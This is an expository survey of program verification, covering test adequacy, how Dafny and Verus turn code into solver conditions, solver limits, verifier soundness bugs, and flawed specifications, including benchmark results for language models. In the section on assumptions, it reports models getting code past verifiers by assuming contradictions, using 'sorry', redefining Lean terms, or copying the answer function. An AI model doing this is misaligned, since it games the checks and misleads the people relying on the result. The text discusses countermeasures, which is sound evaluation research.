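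With finitely many alternatives, a finite adequate set always exists, because it needs at most one input for each alternative that differs from the program. For the five prime programs from earlier, the inputs 1 and 5 suffice because `buggy` is wrong about 1, `only3` is wrong about 5, and the other three are correct. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) also proves that the expected number of inputs needed is at most the logarithm of the number of programs.

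Bergadano and Gunetti describe a way to build an adequate set:

1. Find an alternative that agrees with the program on all the tests so far.
2. Look for an input on which the two differ, and add it to the tests.
3. If they are equivalent, discard the alternative.
4. Repeat until no alternatives are left that pass all the tests.

This method is guaranteed to work only if an algorithm can decide whether two of the programs are equivalent, which is impossible in general. The implementation searches for a difference for a limited time, so it can mistake different programs for equivalent ones.

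For any limit on program length, there is a finite test suite that rejects every incorrect primality checker, provided the checker is within the limit and always finishes. But no single algorithm can produce such a suite for every limit.

Other researchers restricted the kind of program instead. Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* considers only control structures that a finite-state machine can represent. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991) state their assumptions about the program as explicit hypotheses, and the stronger these are, the fewer tests are needed. They call a test set unbiased if it rejects no correct program (completeness) and valid if it accepts only correct ones (soundness).

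For example, `buggy` and `almost` are each right about at least one prime above 100. Assuming that they are right about all such primes would be correct for `buggy`, whose only mistake is at 1, but wrong for `almost`.

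## SMT-based verifiers

Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus try to prove that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, including inputs that no test has tried. They use an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a logical formula or shows that none exist. Their designers aim for soundness, so these verifiers reject many correct programs.

### From a program to formulas

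The verifier's input consists of code, a specification and annotations, which help with the proof but don't run. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a Verus function that finds the largest element of a list. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
fn max_element(a) -> max
    requires  len(a) > 0
    ensures   for all  k in 0..len(a):  a[k] <= max
              for some k in 0..len(a):  a[k] == max
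{
    max = a[0]
    for i in 1..len(a)
        invariant  for all  k in 0..i:  a[k] <= max    // bound
                   for some k in 0..i:  a[k] == max    // member
    {
        if a[i] > max { max = a[i] }
    }
    return max
}
```

A range such as `0..i` includes 0 but not i. The precondition (`requires`) is that the list isn't empty. The postcondition (`ensures`) is that no element is larger than the result and that the result is in the list. The invariants, `bound` and `member`, are the same two claims about the part of the list the loop has already covered.

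The verifier translates all this into verification conditions, formulas that together imply that the program meets its specification. For statements other than loops, it can do this mechanically by working backward. For example, suppose some property of `max` must hold after the line `if a[i] > max { max = a[i] }`. Before that line, the property must hold for `a[i]` if `a[i]` is larger than `max`, and for the current value of `max` otherwise.

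Working backward fails for loops because the number of passes isn't fixed in advance. Verifiers therefore use Hoare's rule for loops and take the invariant from the annotations. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues state the rule in *WybeCoder* (2026).

Write n for the length of the list, m for the current value of `max`, and I(i, m) for the two invariants together:

$$I(i,m):\quad \forall k\,(0 \le k < i \Rightarrow a[k] \le m)\;\land\;\exists k\,(0 \le k < i \land a[k] = m)$$

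The loop then produces an entry condition, a preservation condition and an exit condition:

$$\text{entry:}\quad n > 0 \Rightarrow I(1, a[0])$$

$$\text{preservation:}\quad 1 \le i < n \,\land\, I(i,m) \Rightarrow I(i+1, \max(m, a[i]))$$

$$\text{exit:}\quad n > 0 \,\land\, I(n,m) \Rightarrow \text{the postcondition holds for } m$$

Verus also has to show that a[0] and a[i] exist whenever the program reads them. For a[0], this follows from the precondition.

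The entry condition is true because a[0] is the only element covered so far. The exit condition is true because I(n, m) is the postcondition. For preservation, the solver looks for values that make the left side true and the right side false. If `bound` failed after a pass, some position p from 0 to i would hold an element larger than the new maximum. But if p is less than i, the old invariant gives a[p] ≤ m, and the new maximum is at least m. If p equals i, the new maximum is at least a[i] by definition. `member` can't fail either, because the new maximum is either a[i] or the old m, which was already in the list. No counterexample exists, so the preservation condition is true.

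*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works through a very similar function. The solver query for preservation is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds many axioms about lists and other standard constructs. Dafny has an extra step, in which it translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, 2025). The Boogie tool then generates the conditions and passes them to a solver such as Z3.

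The verifier accepts the program only if the solver shows that none of the conditions has a counterexample. It rejects the program if the solver finds a counterexample, returns "unknown" or runs out of time. If the programmer had typed `a[i] < max` by mistake, one counterexample to preservation would be the list [1, 2] with `i` = 1 and `max` = 1. Both invariants hold before the pass, but `max` stays at 1 although `a[1]` is 2.

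### A correct program without its invariant

Deleting the `member` invariant from the correct program leaves the code unchanged, and the entry and preservation conditions are still true for `bound`. But the exit condition now requires that if no element is larger than m, then m is in the list. That is false for the list [1] and m = 5, so the verifier rejects the program.

No run of the program reaches m = 5 on this list, but the verifier can't exclude that value because the invariant is its only information about `max` after the loop. Deleting `bound` instead causes a similar failure, with the list [1, 2] and m = 1.

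A better solver wouldn't help here, because the exit condition really is false. A counterexample to a verification condition therefore doesn't always reveal a bug in the program. Someone still has to work out whether the code is wrong or an annotation is too weak, and Gloeckle and colleagues complain that SMT-based tools give little guidance about this. (With "for all" statements in the query, the solver often can't confirm a counterexample at all and answers "unknown".)

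Invariants are not executed, so the program behaves the same with or without `member`. If the specification alone determines $Y_x$, both versions belong to $Y_x$, but the verifier accepts only the one with the invariant. Rice's theorem implies that every sound verifier rejects some correct programs, but adding the one-line invariant prevents this particular rejection.

### True conditions that the solver cannot prove

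A verifier may reject a correct program even when its annotations are suitable and all its verification conditions are true, because the solver fails to prove one of them.

A common cause is the "for all" statement. An invariant such as `bound` covers infinitely many values of k, so the solver has to choose which ones to try. Shah and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the verifier supplies patterns to guide this choice. With the pattern a[k], the solver applies the invariant to a position p only once the term a[p] appears in the query. This works for `max_element` because the search for a counterexample introduces a[p]. In other cases, no matching term appears, so the solver never uses a fact it needs.

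Wang, Guanciale and colleagues (2025), in *Dissect-and-Restore*, ran into such problems with a Dafny program that finds the largest sum of any contiguous part of a list. An inner loop adds up the elements of a list, `slice`, and its invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the elements covered so far. Dafny could not prove that a pass preserves this invariant until they added an assertion that dropping the last of the first `end + 1` elements of `slice` leaves the first `end` elements. Dafny can prove this fact without help, but its proof search did not include the fact until they added the assertion.

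That result used a specification chosen to suit the loop. The original specification defined the sum of a list as its first element plus the sum of the rest, whereas the loop adds each new element to the sum of those before it. Both give the same total, but proving this takes induction on the length of the list, which Dafny didn't find. Wang and colleagues recommend leaving the specification in its most readable form and proving a lemma that connects it to the code, rather than rewriting the specification to suit the loop.

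Multiplication causes a different kind of failure. No algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers that involves multiplying variables by each other, so solvers have only partial methods for this nonlinear arithmetic. Even the prime task needs such statements, since "d divides n" means that n = d × k for some k. Shah and colleagues left nonlinear arithmetic out of their solver, Sundance, and excluded queries that use it from their tests.

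A program in Gloeckle and colleagues' paper shows how hard it is to predict what a solver will manage. The program adds up the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers, and the specification gives a formula for the result:

$$15 \cdot \text{result} = n(2n+1)(24n^3 - 12n^2 - 14n + 7)$$

GPT-5 wrote the program with an invariant in a factored form, where i is the number of terms added so far:

$$15 \cdot \text{total} = i(2i-1)(2i+1)(12i^2-7)$$

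Their system passes the conditions to the solver cvc5 and lets the model prove any that remain in Lean. The automatic step proved the loop's conditions, although the invariant contains a fifth-degree polynomial, but not the final condition, that the two formulas agree when i = n. Proving this by hand takes one line of algebra, but GPT-5 needed a lemma with an 82-line proof in Lean. This may be partly because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so some ordinary rules of algebra don't apply.

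A solver may also run out of time. Shah and colleagues compared solvers on 4,086 conditions from four Verus projects. The projects' developers had already verified these conditions with Z3, so if Z3 was right, they are all true and any failure to prove one would cause a false rejection.

| Solver | Proved within 1 second | Within 10 seconds | Within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, writing out proofs | 62.1% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
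| cvc5, writing out proofs | 60.7% | 90.5% | 95.3% |
| Sundance, writing out proofs | 75.4% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Alt-Ergo | 54.1% | 77.4% | 82.8% |

Z3 proved 99.8% of conditions within 60 seconds when it didn't have to write out proofs. That figure doesn't measure how Z3 performs on new code, because developers rewrite a program until Z3 can verify it. A verifier rejects a program if even one condition is unproved, so a small failure rate per condition can cause many rejections. If a solver proves 95.3% of conditions and failures are independent, it fully proves a program with ten conditions only 62% of the time.

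A proof that previously succeeded can fail after a harmless edit. Renaming a variable, for example, can change the order in which a solver searches for a proof, turning a quick proof into a timeout. Shah and colleagues call this instability a major challenge for SMT solvers.

Lean proofs can also break, but more predictably, because they often refer to the details of a function's definition. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 458 altered versions of programs from the VERINA benchmark, proved in Lean that each behaves exactly like the original, and checked the original proofs against them. When the only change was to move a function's body into a helper function, 2.2% of the benchmark's own proofs still worked, as did 10% to 25% of the proofs from three specialized models. Most of the failures were superficial. Among the structural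 changes where such a repair was possible, changing one name in the proof fixed 51 of 54 failures of the benchmark's proofs and 58 of 85 failures of the models' proofs.

### What acceptance depends on

Wilf and colleagues describe Verus as sound with respect to the specification, up to the trusted base. The trusted base is the software and assumptions that must be right for acceptance to mean that the program meets the specification. If the specification leaves out something the user wanted, Verus can accept a program that lacks it.

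The soundness of a Dafny proof depends on the translation into Boogie, the generation of verification conditions, the axioms about Dafny's built-in types, and the solver. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in the solver Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5. Anyone who runs the program also depends on the compiler, which could produce a program that behaves differently from the verified source code.

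Nezamabadi and colleagues report that researchers have found soundness bugs in both Dafny's verifier and its compiler. Some of them used fuzzing, which runs a tool on many automatically generated inputs. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), fuzzing also led developers to fix fifty bugs in Frama-C. It exposed soundness bugs in commercial tools that hardware companies use to approve chip designs.

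Even if the solver is perfect, a mistake in the translation can lead to a false acceptance. Ling, Dardinier and colleagues (2026), in *Sound State Encodings in Translational Separation Logic Verifiers*, give an example that involves permissions to use memory. In their source language, a method can hold any number of small read permissions for the same memory location. The intermediate language has only fractions, and the fractions for one location can't add up to more than 1. A tempting translation turns k read permissions into the fraction

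$$1 - \frac{1}{2^k}$$

so that one permission becomes 1/2 and two become 3/4.

Suppose a method receives three references, x, y and z, with one read permission for each. If all three refer to the same location, the method runs a statement that is always an error. A caller can trigger this error by passing the same reference three times. In the translated program, however, the method would then hold 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 3/2 of a permission for one location, which is impossible. The verifier therefore rules out this case and accepts the method.

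The translation fails because the order of adding and translating permissions changes the result. Adding two permissions and then translating the sum gives 3/4, while translating each one and then adding gives 1. Ling and colleagues prove that a translation is sound if this order doesn't affect the result and the translation meets several other requirements. They also show that violations of these requirements explain previously reported soundness bugs in the verifiers Prusti (for Rust), Nagini (for Python), and VerCors.

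How much such bugs matter in practice is debatable. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* argues for testing verifiers but questions how dangerous their bugs are. An ordinary programmer is unlikely to write a wrong program that happens to trigger one. A model that makes thousands of attempts against the same verifier has more chances to do so, though there is a much easier way to get a wrong program accepted.

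### Assumptions in the source code

Verification languages let programmers assume statements without proving them. In Verus, `assume(P)` adds the statement P to the facts the solver may use. If P is false, every conclusion follows from it, so `assume(false)` makes any postcondition provable. The attribute `external_body` makes Verus accept a function's specification without checking its code. Lean's `sorry` stands in for a missing proof.

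Programmers legitimately use these features to postpone part of a proof or to describe a library they can't verify. Wilf and colleagues use a version of `max_element` that contains only `external_body`, `assume(false)` and a placeholder result. Verus accepts this function, which lets them check that a specification is well formed before anyone has written a solution. But if a model could submit the same function as its answer, Verus would accept it even though it doesn't read the list.

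Models have used these features to get past a verifier. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write and verify 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and had another model review the programs the verifiers accepted. Dafny accepted Gemini-3 Flash's solutions to 55.8% of the problems, but solutions to only 40.3% also passed the review. Across the benchmark, some of the solutions that failed the review assumed a contradiction or used `sorry`. Others replaced the algorithm in the task with something simpler, such as a data structure without its usual speed-up. These simpler programs meet the formal specification, so they are false acceptances only if the task requires a particular algorithm.

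An evaluator can prevent the first sort of cheating by rejecting any submission that adds assumptions, much like the ban on `eval` discussed earlier.

The check has to cover more than a few forbidden words. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes how redefining a name can weaken a theorem without changing its text. Lean's mathematical library uses `IsGreatest` to mean that a number belongs to a set and that no member of the set is larger. If a submission redefines the term to mean only that the number belongs to the set, a theorem with the same text becomes much easier to prove. For `max_element`, this would drop half of the postcondition.

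Lwin therefore compares each theorem with the original, rejects new definitions that change its meaning, and lists every axiom that the proof uses. On 100 software verification tasks, Claude Opus 5 at high effort solved all of them under the benchmark's rules, but only 96 when the audit excluded proofs that depend on disallowed axioms. For GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort, the number fell from 100 to 88. The models aren't necessarily responsible for the difference, because lemmas already in the projects can depend on such axioms.

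### Reducing the trusted base

Researchers have tried to verify the verifiers themselves. Nezamabadi and colleagues wrote a verification condition generator and a compiler for part of Dafny, including loops, arrays and recursive methods, and proved both correct in the proof assistant HOL4. The compiler translates Dafny into CakeML, a language that already has a verified compiler to machine code. They also proved the verification conditions for two example programs in HOL4, so those proofs don't depend on an SMT solver. The compiler still takes its input from an extended version of Dafny's front end, which remains in the trusted base.

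Another approach is to have the solver produce a proof that a separate program can check. Sundance does this whenever it reports that a condition has no counterexample. Shah and colleagues checked all the proofs from their experiments, and every check succeeded except one that timed out. The checker can call other SMT solvers for individual steps, so some trust in solvers is still necessary. The proof also covers only the formula that the solver received, so it would not have caught the faulty translation of permissions.

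Solvers can prove fewer conditions in a given time when they must also write out proofs. Of 11,674 conditions from Dafny projects, Z3 proved 98.0% within 60 seconds without proof output and 66.5% with it. Shah and colleagues note that program verifiers do not check solver proofs in practice.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a finished proof. Models, solvers and other tools can help find the proof, but their mistakes can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. The kernel can have bugs too, though Amrollahi and colleagues describe soundness bugs in it as rare. Checking proofs with a second, independently written kernel reduces this risk further. Lwin used one to check two large proof projects, one about 28,600 lines long.

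Even with a small kernel, we have to trust the translation if the program is written in a language other than the prover's. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, verify Rust programs by translating them into Lean. They point out that anyone can recheck the resulting proof from its file, whereas nobody can recheck a Verus verdict outside Verus. But the proof is about the Lean version of the program, so they tested the translation by running both versions of 105 programs on 19,555 inputs. The results were identical every time. These tests are good evidence that the translation works, but they don't prove that it is always right.

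### How much code stays undecided

Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often a model can prove that its own code is right or wrong. They used 189 tasks from VERINA and 153 from VeriBench, another Lean benchmark. For each task, a model received the specification and wrote one program, with up to three retries if Lean could not process the code. If the program passed the benchmark's tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct, and it received Lean's error messages after each failure. If those attempts failed, the model had up to 50 more to prove that the program violates its specification on some permitted input.

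| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.6, VERINA | GPT-5.1, VERINA | Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 15.3% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Proved wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the tests, but neither proved nor refuted | 59.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% | 28.1% |
| Failed a test | 5.3% | 4.2% | 39.9% | 34.0% |
| Lean could not process the code | 19.6% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

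On VERINA, 142 of Claude Opus 4.6's programs passed the tests, and the model proved 29 of them correct, or about one in five. The experiment measures a model's ability to find proofs in Lean, not the error rate of tests. A program without a proof may still be correct, and Amrollahi and colleagues agree that most of the undecided programs probably are. The figures also don't cover Verus or Dafny, where a solver finds much of the proof.

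The row of zeros is also weak evidence that the programs were right, because the models may have failed to find refutations. Gloeckle and colleagues found that 12 of VERINA's specifications are impossible to satisfy because each permits an input for which no output is valid, so every program for those tasks violates its specification. If Amrollahi and colleagues used the same versions of these specifications, the models failed to refute any incorrect program that passed the tests on those tasks.

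The undecided share depends heavily on the model and how much computation it can use. Each call in this experiment could produce at most 4,096 tokens, which is very little for a long proof. Gloeckle and colleagues' system, using the older Claude Opus 4.5 with cvc5 and up to 16 agents per task, reached 74.1% on VERINA. That includes the 12 impossible specifications, for which a proof of impossibility counted as a solution. In *P³* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8% of the tasks in a plain setup and 74.6% when it planned the program and its proof together.

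Gloeckle and colleagues found that VERINA's specifications often contain a function that computes the answer, so a model can copy that function and prove the result with almost no effort. When they rejected such solutions, the success rate of one GPT-5 setup fell from 75.1% to 51.9%.

The largest recent change in results is on VeriContest's competitive programming tasks. When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, produced a proof that Verus accepted on the model's first attempt for only 13.95% of the problems. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems in Lean. The model could revise each proof up to 40 times, but 71% of the proofs passed the first official check. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

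Part of the improvement comes from the chance to revise, so Claude Opus 5.5 was also tested on the benchmark's own Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. With up to ten attempts each, it solved 49 of them, 18 on the first attempt. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have been trained on them. This is less of a concern for the Lean results because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

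Newer models account for much of the difference. On a sample of ten theorems at several effort settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 48 of 50. Both models had the same theorems and kernel, so a newer model may easily prove a program that an older one leaves undecided.

All the VeriContest programs were already known to be correct, and each came with an expert-reviewed specification. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their results will apply to their customers' code, where someone must first write the specification.

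## The specification and what the user wanted

Dafny and Verus check a program against its specification, not against what the user had in mind. If the specification is wrong, a sound verifier can accept a program that the user would reject. The risk grows when a language model writes both the specification and the program, because perhaps nobody has read either one.

### Two acceptable sets

When someone turns a request into a formal specification, there are two sets of acceptable programs. Let $S_x$ be the set of programs that satisfy the written specification and $W_x$ the set of programs that do what the user wanted. A verifier is sound for the specification if $Z_x \subseteq S_x$, and sound for what the user wanted if $Z_x \subseteq W_x$.

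The first property guarantees the second if every program that satisfies the specification also does what the user wanted:

$$Z_x \subseteq S_x \subseteq W_x$$

If $S_x$ contains an unwanted program, the verifier's soundness with respect to what the user wanted depends on which programs it accepts. An incomplete verifier might reject all the unwanted ones, but only by luck, and unwanted programs are often simpler and therefore easier to verify.

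Completeness requires the opposite inclusion. A verifier that is sound for the specification can accept every program the user wants only if $W_x \subseteq S_x$. Otherwise, it must reject some program the user wants, however good its solver is.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give an example in which the task is to return the maximum of a list. A minimal version looks like this:

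```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums, result) { result >= 0 }

method Max(nums) returns (result)
    ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
    result := 0
}
```

A predicate is a named condition that is true or false. The predicate `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result isn't negative, although its name suggests that it checks for the maximum. The program returns 0 instead of 7 for the list [5, 3, 7], but Dafny correctly accepts it because it satisfies the predicate.

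This specification can also be too strict. If the list may contain negative numbers, the maximum of [−3, −1] is −1, which violates the postcondition. No program can then satisfy both the specification and the user, so a sound verifier accepts only wrong programs. If the precondition excludes negative numbers, every correct program satisfies the specification, but so does the program that always returns 0. The two postconditions of `max_element` from the previous section fix both problems.

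Experts also write specifications with gaps. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one in IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. The specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. When researchers used a small patch to stop the system from removing duplicate requests, it still verified.

### Comparing a specification with a reference

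Nobody can compute $W_x$, and Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. A type checker can confirm that a specification is well formed, but *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes that this doesn't show it matches the user's intent. Researchers therefore usually compare a generated specification with a reference that experts have written or reviewed.

The VERINA definitions given earlier work this way. If $R_x$ is the set of programs that satisfy the reference, a generated specification is sound if $S_x \subseteq R_x$ and complete if $R_x \subseteq S_x$. (Some papers, including Lahiri's, swap the two words.)

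A specification, like a verifier, can be useless if it is only sound or only complete. For example, a specification that no program can satisfy is sound, and one whose precondition excludes every input is complete.

To check one of these properties, Ye and colleagues first ask a model to prove it in Lean. If that fails, they test it on the benchmark's examples, which include a median of 5 valid and 12 invalid cases per task. A counterexample disproves the property, but if all the examples pass, they conclude only that it "might hold". In their 2025 experiments, the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a correct program on the first attempt for 72.6% of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3%.

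Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, did this on a larger scale. They gave models the programs from 762 tasks and had them write contracts (preconditions and postconditions) along with the proofs. Verus accepted 7,081 of the resulting files that contained the required function. Each then went through three checks:

- Verus tries to prove that the precondition is never true or that the postcondition always is.
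- A set of examples tests whether the contract allows correct outputs and rejects wrong outputs and invalid inputs.
- Verus tries to prove that the contract is equivalent to the reference.

The last check uses the same four implications as VERINA's definitions but compares the postconditions on all inputs, including those the preconditions exclude.

One function in the study, `min_sublist`, returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. A generated contract required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection, so for {[1, 2], [3]} it would permit [9]. The function is correct and satisfies this contract, so Verus accepts the file. The contract is still unsound because the reference forbids [9].

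Of the accepted contracts, only 42.3% passed all three checks, 53.5% failed at least one, and the rest had incomplete checks. Some contracts that failed may still be correct, since Verus may fail to prove a true implication, and the postcondition checks can fail over an irrelevant difference on an excluded input. Wang and colleagues had a counterexample or a proof of triviality for 44.7% of the contracts that failed, which is about 24% of all accepted contracts.

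A high acceptance rate can also result from loose contracts, which are easier to satisfy. With the same workflow, the share of tasks on which Verus accepted a file was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner than for Llama 4 Maverick, but DeepSeek-Reasoner's contracts were not clearly closer to the references.

The references also have defects. The researchers picked out 61 that showed warning signs, such as several models writing a stronger contract than the reference, and found apparent defects in 36. Because these 61 were not a random sample, the proportion is weak evidence about the other 701. The reference for `min_array` didn't require the minimum to be an element of the array. All 11 accepted contracts for that task included this requirement, and after the researchers repaired the reference, Verus proved 10 of them equivalent to it. A match with a reference is therefore only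 as reliable as the reference, because $S_x \subseteq R_x$ guarantees $S_x \subseteq W_x$ only if $R_x \subseteq W_x$.

### What examples can show

One example input and output is enough to refute a specification, even without a program. The specification is too strict if it forbids a correct output and too loose if it permits a wrong one. For example, the input [5, 3, 7] with the output 0 refutes `MaxCorrect`. The VeriContest benchmark automates such checks with Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into executable code and runs it on correct and wrong outputs.

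Checking a specification against examples can reveal mistakes that experts miss. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two arrays. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both arrays, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labeled it strong. But an empty result always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include all the common elements. An automated check that replaced correct outputs with altered ones found the gap.

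Passing every example is much weaker evidence. In the VerusEval study, 4,749 accepted contracts passed all the available examples, but Verus proved only 63.2% of them equivalent to their references.

Wang and colleagues took 395 contracts that were equivalent to their references and altered them to find out which mistakes examples miss. They made 943 versions, each stronger or weaker in a known way, and Verus still accepted all 943.

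| Change to the contract | Altered versions | Exposed by the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger precondition (fewer inputs covered) | 394 | 391 |
| Weaker precondition (more inputs covered) | 62 | 46 |
| Weaker postcondition (more results permitted) | 415 | 334 |
| Stronger postcondition (fewer results permitted) | 72 | 0 |

Better examples would expose many of the missed changes in the second and third rows. In one task, the researchers deleted the requirement that N be positive. The suite had invalid inputs, but each also broke another rule, such as the requirement that the array have length N, so the altered contract still rejected them all.

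The zero in the last row has a different cause. The correct outputs in the suite came from running the reference program. Verus had already proved that the program satisfies the stronger postcondition, so its outputs could not contradict it. (This assumes that the program in the file behaves like the reference program.)

Suppose the task is again to return any prime greater than n, and the program always returns the next one. A postcondition that requires the smallest prime greater than n is too strict, because it excludes a correct program that returns 13 for n = 10. Every output of the original program satisfies this postcondition, so running that program never reveals the mistake. Only an example with a different correct output, such as 13, would reveal it.

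### Specifications that permit several results

Silva and colleagues test specifications without a reference. They call a specification strong if it permits exactly one result for each permitted input, and weak if it permits more than one for some input.

To show that a specification is strong, their tool, DafnyCert, writes a small program that calls the method twice on the same input, and asks Dafny to prove that the results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the method's contract, not its code. With $P$ for the precondition and $Q$ for the postcondition, the proof therefore establishes that

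$$P(i) \land Q(i, o_1) \land Q(i, o_2) \Rightarrow o_1 = o_2$$

for every input $i$ and all results $o_1$ and $o_2$.

To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert alters the method's code, keeps the versions that Dafny still accepts, and runs them until one returns something different from the original. For example, one method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given maximum, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, and Dafny still verified it. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

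VeriEquivBench, the benchmark this method comes from, wrongly labels the method's specification strong. Among the benchmark's single-method files, 252 of the 359 specifications labeled strong (70.2%) turned out to be weak. Those labels depend on how a language model produced the specification. Human annotators labeled a second dataset, Dafny-Synthesis, more accurately, and 19 of 218 specifications there were weak despite a strong label.

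A strong specification can still be wrong. One specification in Dafny-Synthesis permits exactly one result for each input, but not the result that the task describes. If a task asks for "any prime greater than n", the specification should be weak enough to permit every such prime.

A strong specification makes it easier to check that the specification matches what the user wanted. All programs that satisfy it return the same results on the permitted inputs, so if one does what the user wanted, they all do, provided the user cares only about those results. Testing one accepted program therefore also tests the specification. This isn't true of a weak specification, because another accepted program may behave differently.

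### Verified programs with no postcondition

A specification can be so weak that verifying a program against it establishes almost nothing about the program's results. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate ten programs for each HumanEval problem.

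Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had a postcondition that didn't refer to any predicate or function defined in the specification, and only 1.9% had one that did. On two harder sets of problems, that last figure was 2.7% and 2.3%.

The cause is probably the example in the prompt, which the researchers copied from the original system. It shows a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program that checks some expected results with Dafny's `expect` statement. Dafny assumes during verification that these checks succeed and tests them only when the program runs. It still proves useful properties of a method without a postcondition, such as that it terminates, but not that its results are right. The evidence that most of the programs work is that 92.6% of all samples passed HumanEval's tests, not that Dafny accepted them.

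The 94.7% figure is stronger evidence than the 1.9% figure, because a method without a postcondition has no stated result to prove. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a postcondition can have content even if it doesn't refer to the specification. For example, a method that doubles a number might have the postcondition `r == 2 * x`, which is complete but refers to no predicate. A postcondition can also pass their check and require nothing, if it refers to a predicate that is always true.

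The researchers then turned to their own system, VCG, which requires such references. Separate agents write the specification, the program and the proof, and the system rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't mention a predicate or function from the specification. It then translates the verified program into Rust. On two benchmarks, they ran the fully verified programs on hidden tests:

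| Benchmark | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| LeetCode problems from VeriContest | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

These failures could come from a loose or mistaken specification, an error in the translation to Rust, a fault in the test harness, or a test requirement missing from the task description. The researchers didn't determine how many failures each cause explains.

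Hidden tests can also miss a bad specification when the program happens to be right. Of the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that passed their hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed VeriContest's checks that the precondition and postcondition accurately describe the task. The other 781 programs may well be correct even though their specifications failed these checks.

### Infrastructure code

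Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, deliberately use specifications that leave details open. Their verifier, Astrogator, checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up computers remotely. The specification is a "formal query" that reads almost like English, such as `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The aim is for users who can't program to be able to read and confirm the query.

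The researchers wrote queries for 21 tasks and had six models write ten programs for each task. They tested the programs on virtual machines, inspected the few they couldn't run, and judged 334 of the 1,260 (26.5%) correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs and 70 incorrect ones, so 79.8% of the programs it accepted were correct.

The 70 false acceptances fall into four groups:

| Why the program was wrong | Programs |
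|---|---|
| It works only under an extra assumption, which was false on the test machines | 61 |
| It also does something unwanted | 7 |
| It uses a feature that the verifier doesn't handle | 1 |
| It depends on apparently undocumented behavior in Ansible | 1 |

Five programs in the first group create the right directory but assign it to a user who doesn't exist. Some programs in the second group restart the computer every time, although the task was to restart it only if necessary. Astrogator allows extra assumptions and actions because a query can't mention every detail. So 68 of the 70 errors come from differences between the query and what the user wanted, and the other two come from the verifier's model of Ansible.

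One task accounts for 49 of the 70 incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted. The task is to copy a file, but its description doesn't specify which machine holds the original. The researchers meant the remote machine, while the accepted programs copied the file from the computer that runs Ansible. Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if that computer had a file with the same contents. Without this task, 93% of the accepted programs were correct, compared with 79.8% overall. A user might easily have meant the computer that runs Ansible, so the overall figure depends a good deal on one ambiguous sentence.

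Astrogator can list the extra assumptions and actions for the user to approve, but in the experiment the researchers ignored these lists and accepted every program that matched its query. A user reviewing the lists would probably have caught some of the 68 errors, though the researchers didn't test this.

### Whether specifications are easier to check than code

Verification replaces the question of whether the program is right with whether the specification is right. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* objects that this only shifts the burden, because a full specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself.

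Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, is more hopeful and argues that if a model writes the code and the proof, people can state the properties they want and stop reading the code, much as they already ignore the machine code a compiler produces. Kleppmann accepts that specifications still take expertise, and that a model translating between formal and ordinary language could lose subtleties, but considers this risk manageable. However, Kleppmann claims that a specification is much easier to write than a handwritten proof, while the objection concerns how hard it is to write compared with the code.

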